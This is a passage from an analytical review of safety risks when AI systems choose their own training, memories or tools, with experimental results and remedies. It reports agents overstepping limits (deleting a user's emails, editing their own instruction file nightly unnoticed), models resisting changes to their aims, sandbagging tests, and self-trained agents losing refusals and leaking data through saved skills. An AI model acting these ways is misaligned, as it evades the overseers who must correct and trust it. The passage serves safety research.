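| Not at all | 0% | 0% | – |
| As a success | 0% | 73% | Refusing |

Only the last choice makes the learner repair the damage.

Real systems are less exposed to this risk than the example suggests. Those that practise only mathematics or code may never encounter a harmful request. A request that the system always refuses scores zero for intermediate difficulty and gives GRPO nothing to learn from. But a system that complies even 5% of the time will do so at least once in about a third of groups of eight attempts. If compliance earns the reward, training will reinforce it.

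The remedy also requires a way to recognise harmful requests. If a classifier mistakes two of the 10 harmful requests for ordinary ones, two of the 12 failures in the "ordinary" group are correct refusals. A system that practised on those 12 failures would spend a sixth of its training unlearning correct refusals. Other safe behaviour is harder to label. An agent that stops to ask before deleting files may fail a test that checks only whether it finished the job.

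The people who design a measure therefore decide whether it counts against safety. They can correct a bad scoring rule for behaviour they can recognise and mark, but the premise is much harder to avoid when they can't mark the behaviour reliably.

### Behaviour that nobody tested

Suppose the developers fix the score and the system passes every safety test. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026, argue that such a pass can lapse as the system changes. They define the estimated risk of something the system produces, A, as

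R_t(A) = expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at time t

The observer accepts A if this risk is at most some limit ε. The certificate fails if one product is within the limit and a later one is over it:

R_t(earlier product) ≤ ε, but R_t(later product) > ε

This argument describes a possible failure but doesn't show that it will happen. Sheth and colleagues define such systems in a way that implies they will become increasingly unpredictable, but acknowledge that this unpredictability doesn't imply a loss of alignment with human values. For example, a system could surprise its developers indefinitely with harmless proofs.

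Safe behaviour can also spread to new situations, just as unsafe behaviour can. Developers rely on this when they train a model to refuse some harmful requests and expect it to refuse others. But self-chosen training can change the balance between the two, and developers have tested only the old balance. Fine-tuning on problems about triangles, for example, changes weights that also affect whether the model refuses a request. A good safety result from before the fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence about the model afterwards, though only experiments can show how much weaker.

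Sheth and colleagues cite a reported incident involving OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. Its user had told it to confirm before acting, but when its working memory filled up, the software that compresses old material dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. The incident shows how a safeguard can disappear during a long task, but the cause was a fault in memory management, so it isn't evidence about what happens when a system chooses its own practice.

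### Keeping up with the choices

At a minute per question, one person would need about 133 hours to read the 8,000 questions in a single round of R-Zero. According to Sheth and colleagues, FunSearch, which searches for new mathematical programs, took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing bins.

But overseers can read a random sample instead of everything. If 1% of the questions are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and reading the sample takes five hours. Developers can also pause between rounds for as long as they like. All the methods in which a model trains on batches of its own questions allow such pauses, and some produce readable records, such as DiagEvo's list of error causes.

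Sampling is less likely to catch rare problems. If only one question in 1,000 is harmful, the chance of finding one in the sample falls to 26%. A reviewer may also approve questions that are individually harmless but together teach something unwanted. Bad behaviour can also be hard to trace to its source. Sheth and colleagues point out that small early differences can greatly change how a long-running system develops, and rerunning the system with one thing changed may therefore not isolate the cause.

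Agents that learn while in use are a clearer case, because they have no natural stopping points. In another incident that Sheth and colleagues cite, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. Overseers could have caught it by reading that one file each morning, but nobody was checking. The premise is therefore true of some systems in practice, but that doesn't make it true of self-directed learning in general. Several proposals for sharing control between people and systems aim to make the premise false.

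### Systems with long-term aims

The four premises don't require a system to have aims of its own. A separate argument concerns systems that have their own aims and plan far ahead. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves and protect their goals from change. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers counteracted them.

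In his March 2008 *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro used a chess-playing robot to explain the reasoning. If the robot learns faster, it will play better in every later game, and faster learning would help with almost any other aim in a similar way. But a change that accidentally altered the robot's aim would spoil every later game too. The robot would therefore try to improve itself carefully and would treat any barrier to doing so as a problem to solve.

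Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games without further training. Course A would raise this to 1,500 and leave its aim alone. Course B would raise it to 2,000, but with probability r it would also replace the aim of winning at chess with that of winning at draughts, and the robot would never win at chess again. The robot prefers B only if

(1 − r) × 2,000 > 1,500, or r < 25%

So the argument predicts that a system will prefer to keep its aim, though a large enough gain can outweigh that preference. This preference matters for self-directed learning because developers sometimes train a system specifically to change its aims. For the robot, such training is course B with r close to 1, which it would never choose if it set its own curriculum.

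This conclusion needs several assumptions beyond intelligence. To begin with, the aim must last long enough for learning to pay. If practice takes c days and then multiplies the system's speed by g, a system with T days left gains from it only if

g(T − c) > T, or T > cg / (g − 1)

Ten days of practice that make a system 20% faster let it get more done overall only if it has more than 60 days left when it starts. A system that aims only to complete the current request has no reason to prepare for next month.

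The argument also requires the system to judge its future by its present aim. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means doesn't require this. In a version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she still paints on the first day, and on the second she no longer has the goal, so she never neglects the means to a goal she has at the time.

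Critics replied in a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She has the goal at that moment, and she knowingly makes sure that the wall will stay unfinished. One commenter put the disagreement as a choice between two things a system might maximise:

- the value of all future states, judged by its aim now
- the value of each future state, judged by whatever aim it has by then

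A system of the first kind protects its aim, while one of the second kind would, if it could, switch to an aim that is very easy to satisfy. Putting either in charge of its own training would be worrying. The commenter expects developers to build the first kind, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. The paper's defender in the discussion found this plausible but pointed out that it is a narrower claim with more assumptions. Omohundro's argument was supposed to hold for almost any advanced system, whereas this one depends on what developers are likely to build.

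A system may have many aims, and some of them may give it reason to accept correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this objection to the related argument that AI systems will resist being switched off. Staying switched on may help with one aim and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what the system will do, one has to know all its aims and how much weight it gives each. The argument about learning has the same gap. If the chess robot also cared enough about following its developers' wishes, it might choose the training that changed its aim.

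Sharadin (2025), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims of this kind need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If anything that makes success slightly more likely promotes a goal, then learning almost anything promotes almost any goal, but we can infer little from that about what a system with limited time would learn.

Finally, the system has to know its own aims and predict how training would affect them. Omohundro expected advanced systems to study themselves closely for this reason. Today's models are poor at this. *Strangers to Themselves* found that an outside model predicted their behaviour better than they did.

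Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the argument that a system will protect its aims. A system might have an aim that refers to its own stored aim, delete part of a very large aim to save space, or start to value retaliation as a way to deter an opponent. He thought the first two were unlikely. The argument's assumptions about time, competing aims and self-prediction limit it more than these exceptions do. A program that applies a budget formula has no long-term aim to protect, so the argument applies mainly to future agents that plan over months and can influence their own training.

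### Control and creativity in open-ended systems

Systems that invent their own tasks indefinitely would put the most strain on oversight, and some researchers consider them necessary. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an open-ended system by its effect on an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting what the system will produce at time T, using only what it had produced up to time t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its products are

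- novel: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
- learnable: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

An observer who stops watching will therefore find later products more and more surprising, while one who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. The noisy television fails the first test because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the pattern of the noise. A television that jumps to an unrelated channel at random fails the second because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

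Hughes and colleagues argue that a system trained once on a fixed dataset will eventually stop producing anything new, so superhuman intelligence will require a system that keeps generating and testing new knowledge, much as science does. They expect this to bring serious risks, but they treat safety and usefulness as largely the same problem. If people stop understanding what the system produces, they can't oversee it, and by definition the system is no longer open-ended for them. If nobody can steer it, it may produce obscure theorems or useless proteins.

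This is only partly reassuring. Being learnable means that people's predictions improve as they watch, but the definition sets no deadline for that improvement, so it could come too slowly to prevent harm.

Four years earlier, Ecoffet and colleagues had been less sure that anyone could steer such systems. They looked at how well people have controlled evolution, the best-known open-ended process, and found both successes and failures. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and devastated other wildlife, and an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". The breeders could choose which foxes reproduced in every generation, while nobody could direct the toads after their release. That difference is a reason to prefer systems that developers can inspect and adjust between rounds.

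Ecoffet and colleagues also question whether tighter control is always better. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet people use birth control and pursue art, justice and love. Much of what they value came from departing from what evolution selected for. An open-ended system might likewise turn out better than its explicit incentives, but nothing guarantees that people would welcome its departures. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and instead suggest experiments. One is to run a system for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies turn out similar, the system's development is at least somewhat predictable. Another is to test whether a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one.

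Sheth and colleagues take the most cautious position. They describe a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public library of skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. The example fits the trade-off but doesn't establish it. A project that has neglected security can often fix many of its problems without becoming slower or less inventive, so the trade-off is strict only for a system that already makes the best use of its safeguards.

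They also answer three opposing views. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control, and they reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in an open one. The second is that open-ended search can make other models more robust by finding their weaknesses. They accept this, but say the search still needs its own safety checks. The third is a fear that precautions will be useless or will hold back science, and they reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly.

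That last reply brings them close to Hughes and colleagues, who want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness together. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the safety work must come first. Sheth and colleagues say in one place that researchers must address the risks before "further development", and elsewhere only before large-scale deployment. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend, because many of the experiments that Ecoffet and colleagues propose need a working open-ended system to study. Hughes and colleagues add that some failures will be impossible to foresee, so people will need ways to notice and fix them as they arise.

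### Who benefits from accurate self-knowledge

Better competence estimates can both improve and reduce safety. To see the benefit, suppose an assistant faces 20 tasks on which mistakes have serious consequences, and it would fail 10 of them. If it can identify eight of those 10 and pass them to a person, it makes two mistakes instead of 10.

The same ability would help a system that someone is misusing, or one with harmful aims of its own. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action can expose a harmful operation, so an agent that knows when it will fail is more dangerous. If each failure has a 10% chance of being noticed, the chance of discovery is 65% after 10 failures and 19% after two.

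Self-knowledge would also help a system that deliberately underperforms on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a system can solve 80 of 100 questions and wants to score 50. If it believes it can solve all of them, it will try on 50, deliberately answer the other 50 wrong, and score about 40. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets in this way by enough for developers to notice. They conclude that overconfidence limits some risks for now, but warn that calibration could improve quickly.

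The two kinds of misuse depend on different skills. To hit the target score, the system only needs to know its average accuracy. If it gets 80% right, it can try on 62 or 63 of 100 questions and score about 50%. Simple rescaling can correct an overconfident estimate of that average, so overconfidence offers little lasting protection against sandbagging. Avoiding failures requires discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it will get right and which it will get wrong, and rescaling can't supply that. Discrimination also lets an assistant pass the right tasks to a person and lets a learner find its weaknesses, so developers can't withhold it from harmful uses without losing it for these useful ones.

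Developers have some choice about where the estimate comes from. They can keep a record of checked results and use it, or a separate model that reads it, to decide when to take a task away from a system, even if the system can't judge this itself. A misaligned system without access to that record would gain nothing from it. Someone with a copy of the model and enough patience could still build their own record.

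## Experiments on safety after self-directed learning

Researchers have tested the safety argument by measuring how a system responds to harmful requests before and after it learns. In most of these tests, the system became less safe. It is much less clear that directing its own learning caused this, because people chose the tasks in several of the experiments, and ordinary training can have the same effect.

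### Training on self-made tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four Absolute Zero models, which had trained on coding tasks they wrote themselves. The researchers compared each model with the Qwen2.5 model it started from, using three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (more than 21,000). They also gave the two coding models 160 RedCode-Gen requests for malicious code. The table shows the share of safe answers before and after self-training, except in the last column, which shows the share of refusals.

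| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops mean little on their own, such as the 7B model's loss of 18 safe answers out of 400 on HarmBench. But the drops on SALAD-Bench are far too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the test. Shao and colleagues also repeated the self-training with one ordinary and one coding 7B model, running HarmBench every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. The share of safe answers gradually fell as training went on.

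These were base models, however, which have learned to continue text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants and refuse harmful requests. Before any self-training, the four models gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests, although nobody had tried to trick them. Some of their other answers may have counted as safe only because they were muddled or off the point, and a model that gets better at answering questions will give fewer of those. The results therefore show that self-training made the models' output more harmful, but they are weaker evidence that it destroys safety training, because these models had little safety training to begin with. The coding models did refuse about a third of the requests for malicious code at first, but after self-training they refused almost none.

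Two other systems in the study started from models with more prior training. One was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had trained as an assistant. It became less safe after training on environments and planning tasks that a language model had invented. The other was SEAgent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its "curriculum generator" writes harder tasks as the agent improves, so the system largely chooses what it learns.

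SEAgent completed something unsafe in 55.3% of 140 test cases, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for cases involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. The category figures are rough because each category has only about 14 cases.

Part of the overall increase is probably due to greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor had risen from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. But the agent also seems to have become more willing to do harmful tasks. GPT-4o judged whether it intended to do something unsafe, and the rate of unsafe intent also rose in most categories. In one case, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, but the self-trained one began working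 on the video.

### Learning stored in memory

An agent's safety can also change while its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 software problems three times and write down the strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems, up from 46%. The researchers then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code. Adding the notes lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced code that counted as a successful attack, so usable malware increased less than refusals fell.

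The prompt changed along with the notes. The original was a single sentence calling the agent a helpful coding assistant, while the later one also told it to use the strategies from its earlier successes. That instruction might have made the agent more compliant even without the notes.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a control for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, an April study by a different group from the one behind Absolute Zero. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as web agents and as planners for a simulated household robot. The agents learned only from harmless tasks. In one set-up, they drew on a fixed store of workflows from earlier tasks. In the other, they added lessons to their memory after each task, and the program put the three most relevant lessons into the prompt for the next task.

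All seven models did more harm on all three safety tests when they used the fixed store. In a control experiment with the growing memory, the researchers removed the lessons and expanded the agent's general instructions to keep the prompt the same length. The table shows how many of 100 harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

| Model | Before learning | With lessons from memory | With longer instructions instead |
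|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the decline in safety, while the length of the prompt had very little effect. The control isn't perfect, because the longer instructions stated extra constraints, which may have made the agents a little more careful.

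The lessons were about how to complete tasks. A typical one for the household robot was to locate an object before trying to use it. None covered when to stop, and retrieving more of them at once made the agents less safe. Annotators examined cases in which the lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved either a routine procedure or an action that is dangerous only in some settings, such as lighting something. In the household tests, though, between 18% and 39% of the cases, depending on the model, occurred because the lessons had corrected output formatting that had previously stopped the agent from completing the task. Those agents had become more competent, but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

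In the household tests, the rate of harmful actions rose sharply at first and then levelled off, and no model's rate returned to its original level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, a Qwen3-32B web agent went from about 52% unsafe responses to just over 55%, or roughly 20 more of the 657 test cases. Zhao and colleagues fairly describe this as a continued decline in safety, but it was slow.

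Memory can also change an agent's behaviour suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it began offering refunds nobody had asked for. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had apparently learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

The researchers then wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history in which some bad habit had usually worked. In one run, GPT-5 followed the habit in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. Neither did so in any case without the history. These cases show that agents will follow a misleading record, but not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

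The risk is more obvious when some of the experience is harmful. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones and let agents save what they had done as reusable skills. In their example, a user asks for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts on a fresh copy of the project, and the agent installs the leaking script again. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests.

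### Frozen twins and a search for failures

An agent may respond safely one day and unsafely the next without having learned anything in between. To separate the effects of learning from chance, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) paired each learning agent with a copy that received the same tasks but couldn't update itself.

The agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The benchmark has 48 task sequences. In each one, an agent works through five ordinary tasks, receives feedback, and may rewrite either its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then switch off learning and give the agent five tasks on which a careless habit could do harm. For instance, an assistant that has learned to give complete answers might include an access code in a message to someone who doesn't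 need it.

Across three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna), the learning agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, while the twins completed 35.7%. The learning agents also behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, which the twins never did.

Those two figures do not estimate how often learning makes an agent unsafe, because the researchers searched for tests that would produce such a contrast. For each sequence, they started with 12 candidate tests and kept five that a non-learning agent had handled safely. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to try to find a version that the learning agent failed and its twin passed.

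A search like this can find a contrast even where none exists. Suppose two identical agents each fail 20% of the time, purely by chance. On any one test, there is a 16% probability (0.2 × 0.8) that the first fails and the second doesn't. Over six independent versions of the test, the probability of finding at least one such result is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁶ = 65%

The search would then record failures by the first agent in 65% of tests and by the second in none. SEABench is less prone to this problem because a language model also judged whether each failure could be traced to something the agent had stored. But the twins' lack of failures is still partly due to the selection.

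The results for every version that the search tried are more informative. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). The learning agent alone failed on 514 versions, and the twin alone failed on 242. The search was looking for versions where only the learning agent failed, so the eight-point gap is probably also too large. Das and colleagues report very small p-values for the gap, but their tests treat rewrites of the same task as independent evidence.

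The benchmark does show that such failures exist and how they come about. For example, one agent wrote itself a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, though it should have hidden them by default. The search found failures more often when agents could rewrite their tools (56% of tests) than when they could rewrite their instructions (39%) or memory (37%).

### What caused the erosion

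Before anyone tested self-directed learners, Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on entirely benign examples could weaken its safety, according to Shao and colleagues. *ThinkSafe* (2026) cites later evidence that training models to reason can have a similar effect, and that restoring their safety afterwards can reduce their reasoning ability somewhat, a loss known as the "safety tax". One proposed explanation is that developers add safety training late and it changes the model only slightly, so almost any further training can overwrite it.

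Shao and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in safety in Absolute Zero. They examined the tasks and solutions that the 7B coding model had produced and found only ordinary coding work. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the correct solutions. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after self-play. Fine-tuning on the solutions therefore lowered the share more than twice as much as the reinforcement learning that had produced them. The researchers suspect that the pressure to perform well on tasks is the main cause. But both copies learned from tasks that a model had chosen, so the comparison does not show whether the choice of tasks mattered.

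Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied training on tasks chosen by people rather than by the model. Qwen2.5 models stayed about as safe or became safer after reinforcement learning on existing mathematics and coding problems, while models fine-tuned on written solutions became less safe. These results agree with Shao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning harms safety more than reinforcement learning does, but conflict with their finding that reinforcement learning in Absolute Zero also harmed it.

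Cho and colleagues also offer a proof. It uses the same idealised form of reinforcement learning as Song and colleagues, with w = e^(reward/β) as each answer's weight. If s is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the share of safe answers to a given request changes by

covariance of s and w / average of w

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time. If refusing and complying receive the same reward, the covariance is zero and the model still refuses 80% of the time. If the reward for complying doubles that response's weight, refusals fall to 0.8 / (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or 67%. A reward that checks only mathematics answers is zero for both responses, so the proof predicts no loss of safety.

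The safety argument is about whether practice on mathematics also changes refusals. The formula cannot test this, because it treats each request separately and so assumes that there is no such side effect. The experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that the side effect can be very small.

To find out whether self-direction adds to the danger, researchers would need to compare it with the same amount of training on tasks chosen by people, a control these studies lack. They could make several copies of one model, let half write their own coding tasks, and train the other half on coding tasks selected by people, using the same algorithm and number of steps. They would then run the same safety tests on all the copies. Absolute Zero's 7B coding model went from 70.5% to 63.5%. Self-direction would have added nothing to that loss if the copies with human-chosen tasks also ended up near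 63.5%, and would account for all of it if they stayed near 70.5%.

A brief search of the literature found no study with this control. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares Absolute Zero with ordinary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but its research questions concern reasoning and changes to the weights, not safety. A rough version of the experiment would take little work. One of the models that Cho and colleagues tested started from the same 7B base model as one of the Absolute Zero models, and developers have released both. Researchers could run the same safety tests on the two, although their training differed in other ways.

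The memory experiments show that agents can become less safe without choosing their own tasks. Zhao and colleagues took the tasks from fixed benchmarks, and in SEABench the researchers wrote and revised them. The agents chose only what to remember or how to change themselves. It is not known whether letting them choose their tasks would make the loss of safety worse.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

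Several remedies undo part of the damage. The figures below come from different systems and tests, so they do not show which remedy works best.

| Remedy | What the researchers measured | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety retraining | Safe answers from the 7B Absolute Zero model (64.0% before self-training) | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Reminder about memories | Malware requests that the coding agent refused (99.4% before it had notes) | 54.4% | 66.9% |
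| Checks on saved skills | Harm in a new session after some malicious tasks | 21.3% | 4.0% |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Harmful outputs that got through, out of 79 | 79 | 23 |

Safety retraining used 1,000 pairs of answers from an existing safety dataset to teach the model which kind to prefer. On HarmBench, it restored 13 of the 18 safe answers that the model had lost through self-training. But it required data from outside the system, and developers would presumably have to repeat it if the model kept training itself. *ThinkSafe* proposes having the model produce the safety data itself, by steering it towards refusing harmful requests and then training it on the reasoning it gives. *ThinkSafe* reports a good balance between safety and reasoning in two families of models, but those models had not chosen their own curriculum.

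The reminder told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules. It had no effect on the agent's success at 50 ordinary software problems, but the agent still refused far fewer malware requests than it had without memories. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tried similar reminders on newer models in February and concluded that they gave "only superficial protection". In the same report, agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not have become less safe, which would be a rare exception to the general pattern.

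**Stored refusals** address the cause Zhao and colleagues identified, a memory full of examples of the agent acting on requests. They added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. When the memory held only successful completions of those tasks, GPT-4o became steadily more dangerous. When it included refusals, even alongside completions, harmful behaviour rose much less. But the agent also began to refuse some harmless tasks, so it completed fewer of them. A deployed agent would have to recognise a request as harmful before it could store a refusal.

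Mao and colleagues' method **checks saved skills** twice. When the agent saves a skill, one model marks any unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. When a later task calls for the skill, the program weighs its usefulness against its risk, and it retires skills that have led to harm. Deleting steps sometimes removed something that later tasks needed. A gentler version first tests the repaired skill on harmless tasks. It cut harm by 16.0 points instead of 17.3 and kept the success rate on ordinary tasks within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's.

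Monitoring depends on the agent's written reasoning. Das and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 agents that had learned were more likely to keep unsupported claims or sensitive details in their plans. They trained a classifier to detect these patterns and had a second model check whatever it flagged. In tests, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

Harmful outputs made up 41% of those cases, far more than a developer would expect in normal use. If only 50 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 35 of them and raise about 92 false alarms, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. The monitor in the experiment also missed almost half of the harmful outputs from agents that had rewritten their tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault lies in the tool it is about to use.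 Some developers do not show the reasoning at all, and the researchers had to leave out Grok 4.3 because its full reasoning is encrypted.

**Drift limits** stop self-improvement when a system has changed too much from its starting point. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026), Qwen3-8B went through up to 20 rounds of self-improvement on each of 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. After each round, a program computed a drift score from changes in the output's meaning, wording, structure and statistical properties. A score above 0.44 ended the run, as did a serious breach of a fixed rule, such as a ban on certain code libraries.

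Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The program recorded 170 rule violations in truthfulness, more than half of them fabrications, and none in coding or mathematics. These main results all come from runs with the limits in place, so they can't show how much drift the limits prevented. The share of tasks that settled on a stable answer is reported as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The tests did not include harmful requests, so they could not have detected whether the system had become less likely to refuse them.

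## Who should decide what an AI learns

People designed nearly all of those remedies. They chose the safety data, wrote the reminders and set the drift limits. A system in full control of its own learning could drop any of these. But if people must design every stage of a system's learning, it can improve only as fast as they work. Liu and van der Schaar think agents will therefore have to take over much of the design.

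### The case for agents that plan their own learning

Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent that keeps improving will meet new kinds of task, and a learning loop designed for one kind often fails on another.
2. The agent will also outgrow the loop, because a fixed design contains assumptions about a weaker learner.
3. If only people can redesign the loop, they will have to step in again and again.
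4. Agents built on language models already have many of the abilities they would need to do it themselves.

"Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning" argues that sustained, general self-improvement requires "intrinsic" metacognitive learning, in which the agent assesses, plans and revises its own learning. In "extrinsic" metacognitive learning, a program that people wrote makes these decisions. People build both kinds of agent, but the two differ in who makes the decisions during learning.

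Intrinsic learning has three components, which the mathematics assistant can illustrate:

- Metacognitive knowledge covers the agent's abilities, the demands of the task and the available ways of learning. The assistant knows that it is weak on circles, that circle problems need certain formulas, and that it can either save notes or change its weights.
- Metacognitive planning decides what to learn and how. The assistant chooses circles and starts with notes.
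- Metacognitive evaluation tracks progress and judges the method. If the notes haven't raised its score, the assistant switches to fine-tuning.

People do have to redesign learning loops that depend on one kind of feedback for some new tasks. STaR needs questions with known answers, so people would have to change it to teach a robot fine motor skills. But a fixed rule can produce a changing curriculum. MAGELLAN always picks goals by learning progress, and it adapted without a new rule when researchers replaced all its goals partway through training.

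Liu and van der Schaar base their premise about outgrowing the loop on Song and colleagues' finding that a model soon stops gaining from answers it has marked itself. They infer that the model's ability to answer had outpaced its ability to judge. If so, giving the model more of the judging is an odd remedy. Their partial reply is that an agent reviewing a learning plan can look at results over a long period, so it has better information than when it judges a single answer. That helps if the results come from questions with verified answers, but if the agent marked the answers itself, its review will repeat any errors it made in marking.

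Even where a loop does need redesigning, people could revise it every few months or have a separate model do it, which would avoid constant human work without relying on the agent. The evidence that agents are ready to redesign their own loops is also mixed. Liu and van der Schaar cite models that sort mathematics problems by the skill they require and pick useful training tasks, but also models that misjudge what they can do. They find that few systems, if any, revise their own method of learning, which is the ability the argument most depends on.

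### STaR, Voyager and Generative Agents

Liu and van der Schaar illustrate the argument with three systems, in order of how much of their own learning each one controls.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) ran into one of the predicted failures. Under its fixed training loop, the model eventually stopped solving new problems because it learned nothing from the ones it failed. The researchers repaired this with a second fixed rule. They gave the model the correct answer to each failed problem as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. With this addition, the model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger.

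Voyager matters most to the argument because it is the only one of the three that researchers compared with a curriculum designed by people. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed each new Minecraft task. The agent found 63 different kinds of item in 160 rounds of prompting. It found 93% fewer when the tasks came in random order, and it also found fewer with the human-designed curriculum.

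That curriculum was a list of ten steps for mining a diamond, from "Mine 3 wood log" to "Mine 1 diamond". An agent that completed it would have about a dozen kinds of item, including the planks and sticks needed along the way, plus anything else it happened to pick up. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions by how many different items they found, so the version using the list had almost no chance of doing better. Comparing them on getting a diamond would have been a more suitable test of the list. Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of its three runs.

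Voyager also had a lot of human help. People set its overall goal, to discover as many diverse things as possible, told it not to pick tasks that were too hard, and banned building and planting because the agent couldn't check the results from text alone. GPT-4's training data already included a lot about Minecraft, and the same method might plan much worse in a field that few people have written about. Even in Minecraft, GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, which the game doesn't have. For Voyager to build a house, a person had to break the job into steps or criticise the result.

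Voyager's lead is good evidence that a model can plan its own exploration of a familiar game, but it doesn't do much to show that agents plan learning better than people do. In a fairer test, an expert would write a long list of varied tasks and a simple rule for choosing the next one based on what the agent already has. Researchers would then compare the agent's performance under its own plan and under the expert's, scoring both variety and progress toward a specific target such as the diamond.

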